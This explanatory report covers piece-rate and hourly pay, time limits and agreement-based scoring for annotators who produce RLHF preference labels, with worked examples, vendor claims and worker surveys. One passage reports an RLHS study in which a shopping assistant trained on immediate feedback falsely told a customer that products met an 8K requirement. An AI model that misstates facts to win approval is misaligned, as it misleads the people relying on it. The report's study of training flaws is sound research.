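# Piece-rate pay and agreement-based quality control in commercial preference labeling

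## What preference labels are and who produces them

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person judged better. Companies that train language models use these labels to adjust how their models answer, and they buy many of them from outside vendors. The vendors pay annotators, the people who do the judging, by the task or by the hour, and often score them on how well their choices match other people's. Critics often say that paying and scoring annotators this way rewards quick work and safe guesses over the slower work of finding subtle mistakes.

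*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of some 40,000 labeled pairs that the chip company NVIDIA commissioned and released, and includes the annotators' instructions. In one example from the instructions, the prompt is "Who won the Euro 2024", meaning the European football championship. Answer 1 is that Spain won, on July 13 in Munich. Answer 2 is that England won, on July 14 in Berlin. In fact Spain won, on July 14 in Berlin. Answer 1 contains two mistakes and answer 2 only one, but annotators should rank answer 1 higher because it correctly names the winner, which is what the user asked for.

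The annotator picks one of seven options: either answer can be slightly better, better or much better, or neither is valid. The annotator then explains the choice in 10 to 50 words. For this pair, the annotator might write, "Response 1 is better than Response 2. It names the right winner, though it gives the wrong date and city." Annotators may look up facts with a search engine but may not use a language model.

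An annotator who watched the final, knows that Spain won, and checks nothing else makes the same choice. Her written reason will be less detailed, but the usual training method uses only the choice, which doesn't show whether she noticed the wrong date.

### From labels to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the method in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on selected prompts and responses. They then train a separate reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that people would tend to choose. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher numbers.

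The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry formula. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the Spain answer scores 1.5 and the England answer 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that an annotator chooses Spain is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The training penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the annotator chose Spain, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, if she chose England. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty over all pairs.

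The formula depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, and that gap can be estimated from annotators' choices. If nine annotators in ten choose A, the gap that fits best is ln 9, about 2.2. If they split evenly, it is zero. If two answers differ only in a wrong date that nobody checks, the choices split evenly, so the fitted gap is zero and the error doesn't lower the answer's score. If the flawed answer also reads a little more smoothly and six annotators in ten choose it, the gap is ln 1.5, about 0.4, in favor of the flawed answer.

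The reward model then steers the language model. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, write four answers to each prompt, scored them with the reward model, and made the higher-scoring answers more likely. With a reward model trained on their English-language labels, the model's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, went from 62.4 to 87.0. (Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the language model on the pairs directly, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, note. The labels matter just as much in that case.)

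There is some evidence that flaws get through this way. In *RLHS* (2025), a shopping assistant trained on immediate feedback falsely told a customer that two products had the 8K resolution the customer required. The feedback came from a language model standing in for customers, so the example shows how flaws can get through, but not how often they get past human judges.

Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on RM-Bench, where one answer in each pair is correct and the other is not. The English reward model scored the correct answer higher 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect answer was longer. For a reward model trained from the same starting point on the multilingual labels, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The labels evidently made the difference, but the two sets came from different prompts as well as different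 annotators, so how the annotators worked may not explain the whole difference.

### The chain from lab to annotator

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how a lab buys preference data. The lab signs a contract with a vendor, and the two agree on detailed instructions. The vendor then delivers data in weekly batches, typically for six weeks. A smaller contract costs about $500,000. The early batches are for calibration, and the lab expects to throw out more of them than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, it hopes to see its model improve. According to the textbook, some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

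The vendor has a separate contract with the annotator. For the NVIDIA dataset, Scale AI supplied and managed the annotators for general, science and programming tasks, and Translated did so for multilingual tasks. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries or regions took part. Scale AI bases pay on the project, skill and local cost of living. The lab's payment per batch does not determine how much an annotator earns or whether the vendor pays by the piece or by the hour.

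A reviewer, often a promoted annotator, checks and scores the annotator's work before the batch is finished. For *You Could Be Next*, an investigation for The Verge, Josh Dzieza (2026) spoke to more than 30 workers along this chain. One, under the pseudonym Katya, joined several hundred people writing sample prompts, ideal answers and criteria for the vendor Mercor. Each task took hours and then went to other workers for review. Managers referred to the lab only as the "client". An annotator who doesn't know the client can't ask the people who will use the label about an unclear instruction. In an account excerpted by Longreads, a screenwriter named Fowler recalls waiting in line on a 24-hour video call to discuss a task with a reviewer.

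Liu and colleagues analyze the arrangement as a principal-agent problem. The company (the principal) wants careful labels but cannot directly observe how much care the annotator (the agent) takes, and taking care requires effort from the annotator. Their analysis includes only these two parties. When a vendor hires the annotators, the problem arises twice, because the company also cannot see how closely the vendor checks their work. The company can see whether its model improves, but Liu and colleagues point out that this is a late and noisy sign of any one annotator's effort.

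As of late 2026, several kinds of business supply this work. Scale AI and Translated run large managed pools of annotators. According to Dzieza, Mercor began in 2023 as a recruiting service that matched overseas engineers with technology companies, and turned to training data when AI developers kept asking for experts. It now puts its weekly workforce at about 30,000 professionals. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) groups Mercor with Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as labor middlemen for the labs. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI. They also describe startups that build only training environments (simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic grading), software companies that help build environments around their own products, and in-house teams at the labs. Doing the work in-house saves the vendor's margin and keeps training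 priorities secret. On the job site AITraining.jobs, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed 4,968 open roles from 60 platforms on December 5, 2026.

Much of this work has shifted from choosing between two answers to writing and applying rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer must meet. Dzieza reports growing worry in the industry that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable. Programming was an exception because a computer can check whether code runs. For other fields, the labs began to pay professionals to write rubrics. Some workers now write rubrics, some grade other people's rubrics, and some apply them to a chatbot's answers. In the environments that Barber and Denain describe, the grader is often a language model that applies a rubric, and a task with its grader usually sells for $200 to $2,000.

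The size of the shift is hard to measure because the labs do not publish what they buy. Barber and Denain write that the older data vendors "now also sell" environments, which suggests that environments are adding to the older products more than replacing them. The textbook still treats pairwise comparison as the default in RLHF. One reason for it to survive, according to Wang and colleagues, is that nobody can write an automatic check for whether a story is engaging. Rubrics also do not remove the basic difficulty. If the rubric's writer does not think of an error, the grader deducts nothing for it, and a reviewer who missed the same error will approve the rubric.

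### What a disagreement can mean

Most preference tasks have no answer key. The chosen answer is only the better of the two, and both may be wrong or both right. People can also want different things from the same prompt. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair. After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators preferred opposite answers in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other.

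A disagreement like this may be a matter of taste. One prompt in the study asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53, and some people prefer the longer one. Three of the study's authors assigned causes to a sample of the disputed pairs, sometimes several to a pair. Length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the cases in one dataset and 44% in the other, and taste or an unclear prompt contributed in over 75% overall.

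Or somebody may have been careless. Liu and colleagues describe carelessness with one number, the commitment level η, which is the probability that an annotator judges a given task with care. The rest of the time, in their model, she flips a coin. If a share p of careful people would choose answer A, she chooses it with probability

$$\eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

That comes to 0.74 when p = 0.9 and η = 0.6. The result is 0.5 for a pair on which careful people split evenly, whatever η is. It is also 0.5 for a pair with an obvious winner if η is zero. Nobody can distinguish these two cases using only the labels on a single pair.

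Treating a careless annotator's choice as a coin flip is a simplification, and probably an optimistic one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common sources of error, which include longer answers looking more helpful and fluent wrong answers winning. Two hurried annotators who both rely on length or fluency will agree with each other, so checking for agreement won't reveal their carelessness.

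The last possible cause of disagreement is an error that one annotator saw and the other missed. Zhang and colleagues found errors in 14% and 24% of the disputed pairs they classified. In one pair, the user wants an algorithm that finds a generator of a group in number theory, and an answer confidently offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes. An annotator who doesn't know the mathematics could miss the error, because the answer names an algorithm and explains it. These percentages may well understate missed errors, because the researchers could count only the errors they caught. Their list of causes also omits carelessness. Almost any two answers differ in length, so a random click could easily be mistaken for a preference about length.

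Standard practice does little to separate these meanings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* observes that RLHF usually treats disagreement as noise around one fixed preference. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per pair and kept the three that agreed most. If even those were far apart, they dropped the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. Suppose four annotators give −2, −2, −1 and +3, where negative numbers favor answer 1. The filter deletes the +3 and the final label is −2, whether the fourth annotator misread the task or was the only one to look up a claim in answer 1 and find it false.

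### Laboratory studies and the two claims

In a laboratory rater study, researchers recruit people to judge answers, set the pay themselves, and measure how well the participants do. The researchers often know which answer is correct, or have planted a flaw (a seeded error) to see who finds it, which helps them tell careful annotators from careless ones. They can also watch the judging as it happens. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked people's gaze as they compared answers, which shows where their attention went before they chose.

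However, participants in such a study often receive either flat pay, regardless of how well they judge, or a bonus for correct answers. Few commercial annotators work on those terms. The RLHF textbook lists as open questions whether the preferences people give in a professional setting match what researchers intend, and whether repetitive labeling changes the preferences themselves.

Critics of commercial labeling make two claims. The first is that pay per task rewards speed, because an annotator who spends ten minutes checking a date earns no more for the task than one who spends two. The second is that agreement scores reward conformity, because an annotator does better by giving the answer she expects from others than by reporting an error only she has found. The claims need separate tests, because an annotator paid by the hour can still conform, and one whose labels are never compared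 with others' can still rush.

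## How annotators are paid

Whether an annotator loses money by checking facts depends on her contract with the vendor. Suppose a comparison usually takes her 20 minutes and earns her $10, or $30 an hour. Then she gets one that takes 40 minutes because the two answers contain a dozen facts to look up. The table shows what she would earn for it under six forms of pay. The amounts are hypothetical, but vendors or annotators have described each form.

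| Form of pay | Terms in the example | Pay for the 40-minute task | Pay per hour | Who bears the cost of the extra 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | $10 per accepted task | $10 | $15 | The annotator |
| Hourly pay | $30 an hour | $20 | $30 | The vendor or the lab |
| Hourly pay with a maximum paid time | $30 an hour, for at most 30 minutes per task | $15 | $22.50 | The vendor or the lab for ten minutes, then the annotator |
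| Pay by estimated task time | $30 an hour for an estimated 20 minutes | $10 | $15 | The annotator |
| Hourly pay with a per-task bonus | $24 an hour plus $2 per task | $18 | $27 | Mostly the vendor or the lab |
| Piece rate adjusted for quality | $8 to $12 per task, depending on a score | $8 to $12 | $12 to $18 | The annotator, less any gain from a better score |

A piece rate is the same however long a task takes, so the annotator earns less per hour on slow tasks and more on quick ones. If she finishes a $10 comparison in ten minutes, she earns the equivalent of $60 an hour. The vendor pays only for accepted tasks, so she can work for 40 minutes and earn nothing if a reviewer rejects the result.

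Hourly pay shifts the cost of slow tasks to whoever pays the wage, and a maximum paid time shifts part of it back. If the hourly rate is w, the task takes t hours and the maximum is c hours, the annotator earns

$$w \cdot \min(t, c)$$

Up to the maximum, she has no financial reason to hurry. Beyond it, she works for free.

Pay by estimated task time works like a piece rate, even though the contract states an hourly wage. The vendor decides in advance that a comparison takes 20 minutes and pays for 20 minutes, however long the annotator takes. A 20-minute maximum also leaves a slow annotator unpaid for some of her time, but it pays a fast annotator only for the minutes she works. At $30 an hour, an annotator who finishes in ten minutes earns $10 if the vendor pays for the estimate and $5 if it sets a maximum.

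A per-task bonus on top of hourly pay rewards speed less than piece-rate pay does. In the example, the annotator makes $36 an hour if she takes 10 minutes per comparison and $27 if she takes 40.

Adjusting pay for quality could in principle reward careful work, but in the example the best score adds only $2 to the usual $10, which is four minutes' pay at $30 an hour. An annotator who spends 20 extra minutes to earn it makes less than if she had spent that time on other tasks. She may also not get the $2 if whoever sets the score misses what she found.

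Some platforms add a deadline to one of these forms of pay. If the annotator misses it, the task expires and she earns nothing, even for the time she worked before the deadline. At $30 an hour with a one-hour limit, she earns $29.50 for a task that takes 59 minutes and nothing for one that takes 61.

### The lab's contract with the vendor

The table's "vendor or lab" covers two different situations. Suppose the lab pays the vendor $20 per comparison, and the vendor pays the annotator $30 an hour. A 20-minute comparison leaves the vendor $10, and a 40-minute one leaves it nothing. The annotator's manager therefore has a reason to rush her, even though she has no reason of her own to hurry.

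micro1, a vendor, warns customers about this arrangement. It says that many labs pay per task while the vendor has to pay its annotators by the hour, which gives the vendor a strong incentive to push for speed and to stretch the quality terms in the contract. It advises any lab that pays a flat price per task to ask how the annotators get paid. If the vendor instead charges the lab a percentage on top of each annotator's hourly wage, the lab bears the cost of slow tasks and the vendor earns more from them.

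micro1 bills by the hour itself, so it is warning customers about competitors who price differently. The warning still follows from simple arithmetic, and Dzieza's investigation for The Verge describes much the same thing happening. According to people across the industry, a lab often changes its instructions between batches. The new tasks take longer, so the vendor's cost estimate is now wrong, and the vendor either cuts pay or tries to get people to work faster.

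### What vendors recommend

In a guide for its customers, Mercor recommends hourly pay "at least when starting out" and says that many of the top labs it works with have adopted it. Mercor grants that a price per task is easy to budget for and encourages vendors to cut their costs. It objects mainly that annotators paid per task speed through instructions, do the minimum that keeps them out of trouble, and skip hard tasks in favor of easy ones, which leaves the lab with a skewed sample. It adds that when the instructions change and tasks take longer, annotators lose interest unless someone recalculates the rate.

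Mercor also complains that agreeing on a price per task can take weeks, and that a vendor with a fixed price will seek the cheapest labor, review as little as possible and not disclose how it manages people. These problems concern how the lab pays the vendor, and all of them could occur even if the vendor paid its annotators by the hour.

Mercor earns a fixed percentage of annotators' pay. If that percentage were 30, Mercor would earn $30 for an hour's work by a lawyer paid $100 an hour, and $15 for an hour's work by a copywriter paid $50. It therefore earns more when a project uses more hours or higher-paid annotators. The guide acknowledges that vendors paid this way may recommend overqualified annotators, and that annotators paid by the hour have little reason to be efficient.

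Mercor favors hourly pay, but its remedies for inefficiency bring back some of the time pressure. It suggests monitoring how long each annotator takes and dealing with obvious outliers. It also describes several hybrids, and says that a maximum paid time per task will put people off complex tasks and that per-task bonuses can encourage speeding. It expects pay adjusted for quality to cause disputes, because the vendor would have to define an objective quality rating. micro1 also favors hourly pay, saying it encourages double-checking, but recommends auditing annotators' hours against the project average, which annotators who check more than their colleagues will exceed.

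Pareto, another labeling company, takes the opposite side in *Should You Pay Per Task or By Hour?*. It says it surveyed expert annotators, including PhD holders and language specialists, and found that they strongly preferred pay per task. It doesn't say how many people it surveyed or how many preferred it. It argues that experts work faster without losing quality, so an hourly wage undervalues them. If a vendor expects a batch of 1,000 images to take 40 hours and an expert finishes it in 20, a fixed price doubles her hourly earnings.

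Fast annotators may well want piece-rate pay, but they would want it whether or not their speed made them less careful. Pareto sells labeling projects and recruits annotators for them, so it has reasons to appeal to both customers and annotators. It lists not having to pay for downtime as an advantage for customers, so annotators bear that cost instead. It also acknowledges that published research suggests annotators in general prefer hourly pay, and that most crowd work platforms lean toward it.

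The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Pareto accepts hourly pay for tasks that are complex, unpredictable or still changing, which describes much preference labeling. Comparing two answers might take three minutes if they are short and about a football match, but could take an hour if they are long and about tax law. None of the three companies supports its advice with measurements of label quality.

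### What annotators report

The most detailed figures on American annotators come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which organizes some of these workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They recruited people through social media and worker networks, so unhappy workers may have been more likely to respond. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Their jobs ranged from content moderation to rating chatbots, and only some respondents produced preference labels.

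The median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Part-time employees, the largest group, had a median of $14.60, while full-time employees and independent contractors had medians of around $21. Independent contractors, about a fifth of the sample, have no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime pay.

Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said that their employer paid for time when no tasks were available. For someone earning the median wage of $15 an hour and working the median number of paid hours, eight unpaid hours of waiting a week would reduce hourly pay to about $11.76. Only 22 respondents had worked out their hourly pay including waiting time, and 73% of them believed that it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point.

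Qualifying for the work can also be unpaid. Just over half of respondents said they were not paid for qualification tests, and 26% said they were not paid for training. A person can pass a test and qualify for a project but never get a task from it.

Hourly pay doesn't free annotators from pressure to finish quickly. Most of the people in the survey were employees with an hourly wage, yet about 69% of respondents had jobs with "average estimated times" for tasks, and more than half of these said the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on because of the estimate, and 33% did so frequently every week.

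For some workers, the time estimate also limited their pay. A Telus worker who checks YouTube videos for rule violations described a task with an estimate of five minutes and a video that could last three hours. As this worker understood the system, anyone who took ten minutes would be paid for five. Kirn Gill II, who rates search results for Telus, said the company pays $12 to $14 an hour. At the $14 rate, someone paid for five minutes of a ten-minute task would earn the equivalent of $7 an hour. It is unclear from this account whether Telus pays for the estimated time or treats it as a maximum, because there is no mention of what happens to someone who finishes in three minutes.

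A former worker at Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, told the survey's interviewers that some tasks had a one-hour limit. If the worker didn't finish in time, the task expired and the hour went unpaid. In another project, workers had two hours to make an AI system fail and earned nothing if it didn't.

For AlgorithmWatch's 2025 investigation *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, reporters contacted over 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed more than 50 at length, at Outlier and its competitors. They report that at Outlier, a timer records work at the full rate until the allotted time runs out. The annotator can then give up or continue at a reduced rate. Annotators who still haven't finished when the overtime ends get nothing. Two workers on different continents confirmed this rule, though it didn't apply to every project. One teacher with a PhD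 spent two hours reworking a document that the system had flagged for two faults. The teacher fixed one, couldn't find the other, and faced getting no pay when the time ran out.

One interviewee, a PhD student in Brighton named John, joined Outlier at $15 an hour. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. Counting the training, he earned $11.25 an hour. He also spent two hours preparing for a project that never took place. Another Outlier worker, in India, compared pairs of model answers for about three days and earned about $20 to $30, but the company then suspended the account for a breach of policy and paid nothing. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but didn't answer its specific questions. In one of its job advertisements, the company warned that lower rates might apply during onboarding and overtime.

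Workers make similar complaints in lawsuits against these companies. Steve McKinney, a former contractor, sued Scale AI in California in December 2024. According to AlgorithmWatch, he alleges that the company promised $25 an hour during hiring but paid only part of it, allowed too few hours for tasks, and didn't pay for training or overtime. A plaintiff in San Diego sued the next month over overtime and rest periods. These are one side's allegations, and they concern lost wages more than label quality. Dzieza reported in March 2026 that Scale AI was settling, and that workers had filed three class actions against Mercor in the previous six months.

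Mercor pays by the hour, but its annotators told Dzieza that they could still lose pay for slow work. Monitoring software on the annotator's computer records the time, and the company could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. Tasks also had target times. Chris, who used to work in reality television, saw colleagues mention in the project chat that they had exceeded the target on a tricky task, and the next day they were gone. Chris began switching the software off to read instructions, and kept working for free after passing the target time.

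Chris was officially paid by the hour, but in practice there was a maximum paid time, which Chris enforced to avoid being dropped. Chris's recorded hours would have misled anyone who used them to judge how long the tasks took, including Mercor when it set the next target. A retail expert on another Mercor project saw the target fall from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. Like Chris, she switched off the software, and she also got help from chatbots, which the company forbids.

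Pay can also fall from one project to the next. About 5,000 people tagged videos for $21 an hour on a Mercor project for Meta. In late 2025 Mercor ended the project and invited them to do the same job for $16 an hour under a new project name. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza spoke to said that demands rose, time limits shrank and pay fell as projects went on. Mercor told Dzieza that the work is project-based and can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people expecting a full-time job.

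Workers on platforms other than Mercor also wait for tasks and lose work suddenly. On DataAnnotation, Surge AI's platform, workers learn they have lost their job when they log in and find no tasks. Fowler, the screenwriter excerpted by Longreads, says seven projects on four platforms hired and dismissed her between February and April 2026. Mindrift advertised over 5,770 jobs in four months of 2025, but many of its workers said they waited weeks or months after onboarding without getting a task (Pulitzer Center, 2025).

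Annotators who work fast, get lucky and have the right expertise can make decent money, according to Dzieza, who found a playwright earning $10,000 a month. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys that rate in October. A high rate doesn't necessarily mean relaxed terms, because if a vendor pays an attorney $400 an hour and the lab pays the vendor a fixed price per task, every extra minute costs the vendor almost $7.

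### What labs have said about pay

AI developers' research papers give some idea of how the first preference labels were bought, though they contain more about prices than wages. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers at OpenAI used Scale AI's API. They sent a prompt with four possible continuations and received the number of the one an annotator had chosen. A lab can buy labels this way without knowing how the annotators are paid.

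A year later, for a project on summarizing Reddit posts, OpenAI researchers managed more of the work themselves. They hired annotators through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling services, Scale and Lionbridge, and built their own website for the work. They paid an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons an annotator completed, and they paid for training. Annotators still faced some time pressure, because the researchers kept only those who met minimum thresholds for speed and for agreement with the researchers, and later fired the lowest performers. This is the clearest case of a lab stating how it paid for preference labels.

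OpenAI again used Upwork and Scale AI to hire about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes the models that preceded ChatGPT. The company chose the contractors with a screening test and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

Later papers put a price on each label to compare human annotators with AI systems. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates the cost of one human preference label at $0.67, based on an average example of 304 words and the list price of Google Cloud's labeling service, which charged about $0.11 per 50 words. *HRLAIF* (2024) gives a cost of ¥6.3 per pair, or ¥2.1 for each of three annotators' judgments.

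Both figures are costs to the developer, and neither shows whether the annotator was paid by the piece or by the hour. Google's price shows how a vendor can adjust a fixed price for difficulty. Charging by the word accounts for the extra time needed to read a longer answer, but not for the time needed to check it. A 50-word answer with a single obscure claim may need more checking than 300 words of general advice.

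### How common piece rates are in late 2026

Most advertised work now carries an hourly rate. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* reports 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on December 4, 2026, about 80% of all the roles the site listed the next day. The share is slightly higher for coding work, at about 85% (296 of 350 roles) in the site's *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026). The site may earn commissions when people sign up through its links, but that wouldn't obviously affect the form of pay in the listings.

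The remaining fifth of listings don't reliably indicate piece rates, because a listing without an hourly rate might offer a fixed price per task or just leave the pay out. Jobs advertised with an hourly rate may also have a maximum paid time, a target or a deadline. Outlier's annotators signed up for an hourly rate and then found that some of their hours didn't count toward their pay.

Vendors' statements about pay seem to conflict. micro1 says most vendors and clients choose a flat rate per task, while Mercor says many top labs have adopted hourly pay and Pareto says most crowd platforms lean toward it. All three may be right, because micro1 is describing what labs pay vendors, and a vendor can charge labs per task but pay annotators by the hour. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist who studies data work at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, told AlgorithmWatch that not paying for supposedly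 unfinished tasks is "super common" and that workers accept it as a normal part of being paid per task.

Probably only a minority of the contracts offered to English-speaking experts pay a strict piece rate. Hourly pay with some limit on the time per task looks much more common than either a strict piece rate or hourly pay with no limit. This judgment is based on job listings, one survey and several dozen interviews, and it could be wrong for particular vendors or countries.

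The 80% figure also describes contracts, and a lab would care more about labels. One listing may recruit a single physicist or 5,000 people to tag videos, so 80% of roles could account for a much larger or smaller share of the labels that labs buy. Counting labels would require the vendors' payment records, which they don't publish. Annotators could disclose some of the terms, but they sign confidentiality agreements.

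Advertised rates vary widely. AITraining.jobs puts the median at $50 an hour, more than three times what the workers in the union's survey earned in 2025. For roles in law, medicine and finance that are open to US residents, the median advertised rate is $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. An annotator at either company might have the same ten-minute limit on a comparison. If she spent another ten minutes checking her answer, unpaid, that time would be worth $50 at Surge AI's rate and $4 at Volga Partners' rate.

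## How agreement is measured and turned into a score

An annotator who spends ten unpaid minutes checking an answer may still earn more overall if the checking improves her score, because annotators with good scores keep getting work. Without an answer key, that score is often an agreement score, the share of her choices that match someone else's. Her choices may be compared with the answer someone chose in advance for a gold question, the choices of other annotators who judged the same pair, or a reviewer's choices.

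For OpenAI's 2019 experiments, Scale AI mixed benchmark questions with known answers in with the real ones and kept an estimate of each annotator's reliability on them. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the two kinds looked the same at first but became distinguishable as the model trained. An annotator who can recognize the benchmark questions can save her effort for them. An annotator can also lose a point for finding an error that the person who wrote the answer key missed.

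Comparing annotators with each other requires extra labels but no answer key. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts in which most comparisons went to a single annotator, but 10% to 20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool. This method fails when most people make the same mistake. Suppose one annotator in ten looks up dates. If she labels the same pair as two others, there is an 81% chance that neither of them looked up the date, and she will seem careless for disagreeing with them.

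Raters can also agree because they all ignore the same hard part of an answer. Google used to encourage its raters to skip specialized answers they weren't qualified to judge. In late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it began encouraging them to rate the parts of those answers they understood. Two raters who don't understand the chemistry in an answer may still agree perfectly about its tone.

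Unlike an answer key or a majority vote, a reviewer can read an annotator's reason for an answer and be persuaded by it. OpenAI allowed for this in a later project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), where a second annotator often wrote detailed feedback on a finished task and the first had a chance to respond. Review works less well if the reviewer knows less than the annotator. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business told the union's interviewers that reviewers without that expertise had marked down the worker's answers.

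Reviewers who see an annotator's choice before making their own may also agree with it too easily. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest summary comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. The discussions may well have corrected real mistakes, but the 95% figure is a poor measure of how often two researchers would agree when working separately.

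### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of tasks on which two people gave the same answer. It can be high by luck alone, especially when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If two people agree on a share $P_o$ of tasks, and would agree on a share $P_e$ if each kept her usual mix of answers but handed them out at random, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

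Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for anything worse. The table shows three hypothetical pairs of annotators who each judged the same 100 tasks.

| | Choosing the better answer | Marking whether an answer contains an error | Choosing the longer answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same judgment | 45 for answer 1, 45 for answer 2 | 90 for "no error", 0 for "error" | 50 for answer 1, 50 for answer 2 |
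| Different judgments | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.00 |

In the middle column, each annotator marked five answers as wrong, with no overlap. They still agree on 90% of the tasks because errors are rare, but kappa drops to about zero. A vendor that reported only the 90% would hide that its annotators never found the same error.

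Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, but not for habits that two annotators share. In the last pair of annotators, both always choose the longer answer, which comes first half the time, so their agreement looks far better than chance.

For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students relabel 720 pairs of answers from a public dataset that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. Two students judged each pair and could choose either answer or neither. They agreed on 59% of the pairs, compared with about 36% expected by chance given how often they used each option. The published kappa is 0.40, calculated with a version that treats choosing opposite answers as a worse disagreement than one student choosing an answer and the other choosing neither. Removing the pairs with the widest disagreements,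 about 13% of the total, raised raw agreement to 67% and kappa to 0.64.

### What a low score leads to

According to the vendor Claru's marketing page, *Expert RLHF Annotation for Code and Specialized Domains*, annotators who judge video quality must match gold answers more than 85% of the time on every dimension before they join a project. If their agreement later falls below a threshold, the company's system automatically sends them for retraining.

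On other platforms, a reviewer can reject a task, and a worker on a piece rate then isn't paid for it. Workers told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they sometimes got no explanation. One who had worked on several platforms asked, "How can you improve if you don't know that?" Of the survey's respondents, 14% said their employer had made the metrics for staying in good standing completely clear, while half found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. One worker for the contractor Digitive couldn't get a clear answer about what data the company was collecting or why.

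The Outlier worker whose answers the reviewers had marked down could appeal, but appeals take staff time, and managers suggested raising the average with more good work instead. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas described an accuracy target of 97%, with instructions that didn't cover the range of AI answers workers had to rate. At that target, an annotator needs 33 tasks marked correct to make up for one marked wrong, even if the reviewer was mistaken, so it may be quicker to learn what the reviewers like.

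A Telus worker described being scored weekly on quality control tasks. The training covered only ordinary tasks, but several times a week the worker got tasks it hadn't covered. An annotator in that position could lose points on hard tasks for reasons unrelated to how careful she is.

The vendor may also suspend an annotator or remove her from the project. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that vendors often use automated systems that flag workers who miss a metric and may suspend them until they pass another test. Of the survey's respondents, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. Some suspensions have nothing to do with agreement. Another Outlier worker lost three months of work over a supposed breach of the community guidelines, received what looked like a template reply from support, and got the account back only when a manager intervened.

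Vendors can also lower the pay of annotators with low scores, and Mercor's guide for customers describes such a scheme. The workers in the union's survey talked more about losing tasks or whole projects. Losing work is the bigger threat to someone paid by the hour, because they earn nothing without tasks.

### Agreement rates that labs have published

A target of 97% looks odd next to the rates AI labs have reported for their own staff. The table lists figures from three OpenAI projects. In the 2019 project, annotators chose among four continuations, so random choices would match 25% of the time, instead of 50% with two options. The last column therefore rescales each rate as kappa does, assuming people used the options about equally often.

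| Project | Whose choices | Raw agreement | Rescaled for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researcher and annotator, Reddit summaries | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Researcher and annotator, positive-sounding text | 44% | 0.25 |
| | Two researchers | About 60% | 0.47 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researcher and annotator | 77% | 0.54 |
| | Two researchers | 73% | 0.46 |
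| | Two annotators | 72% | 0.44 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Two annotators who made the training data | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| | Two annotators hired only to test the model | 77.3% | 0.55 |

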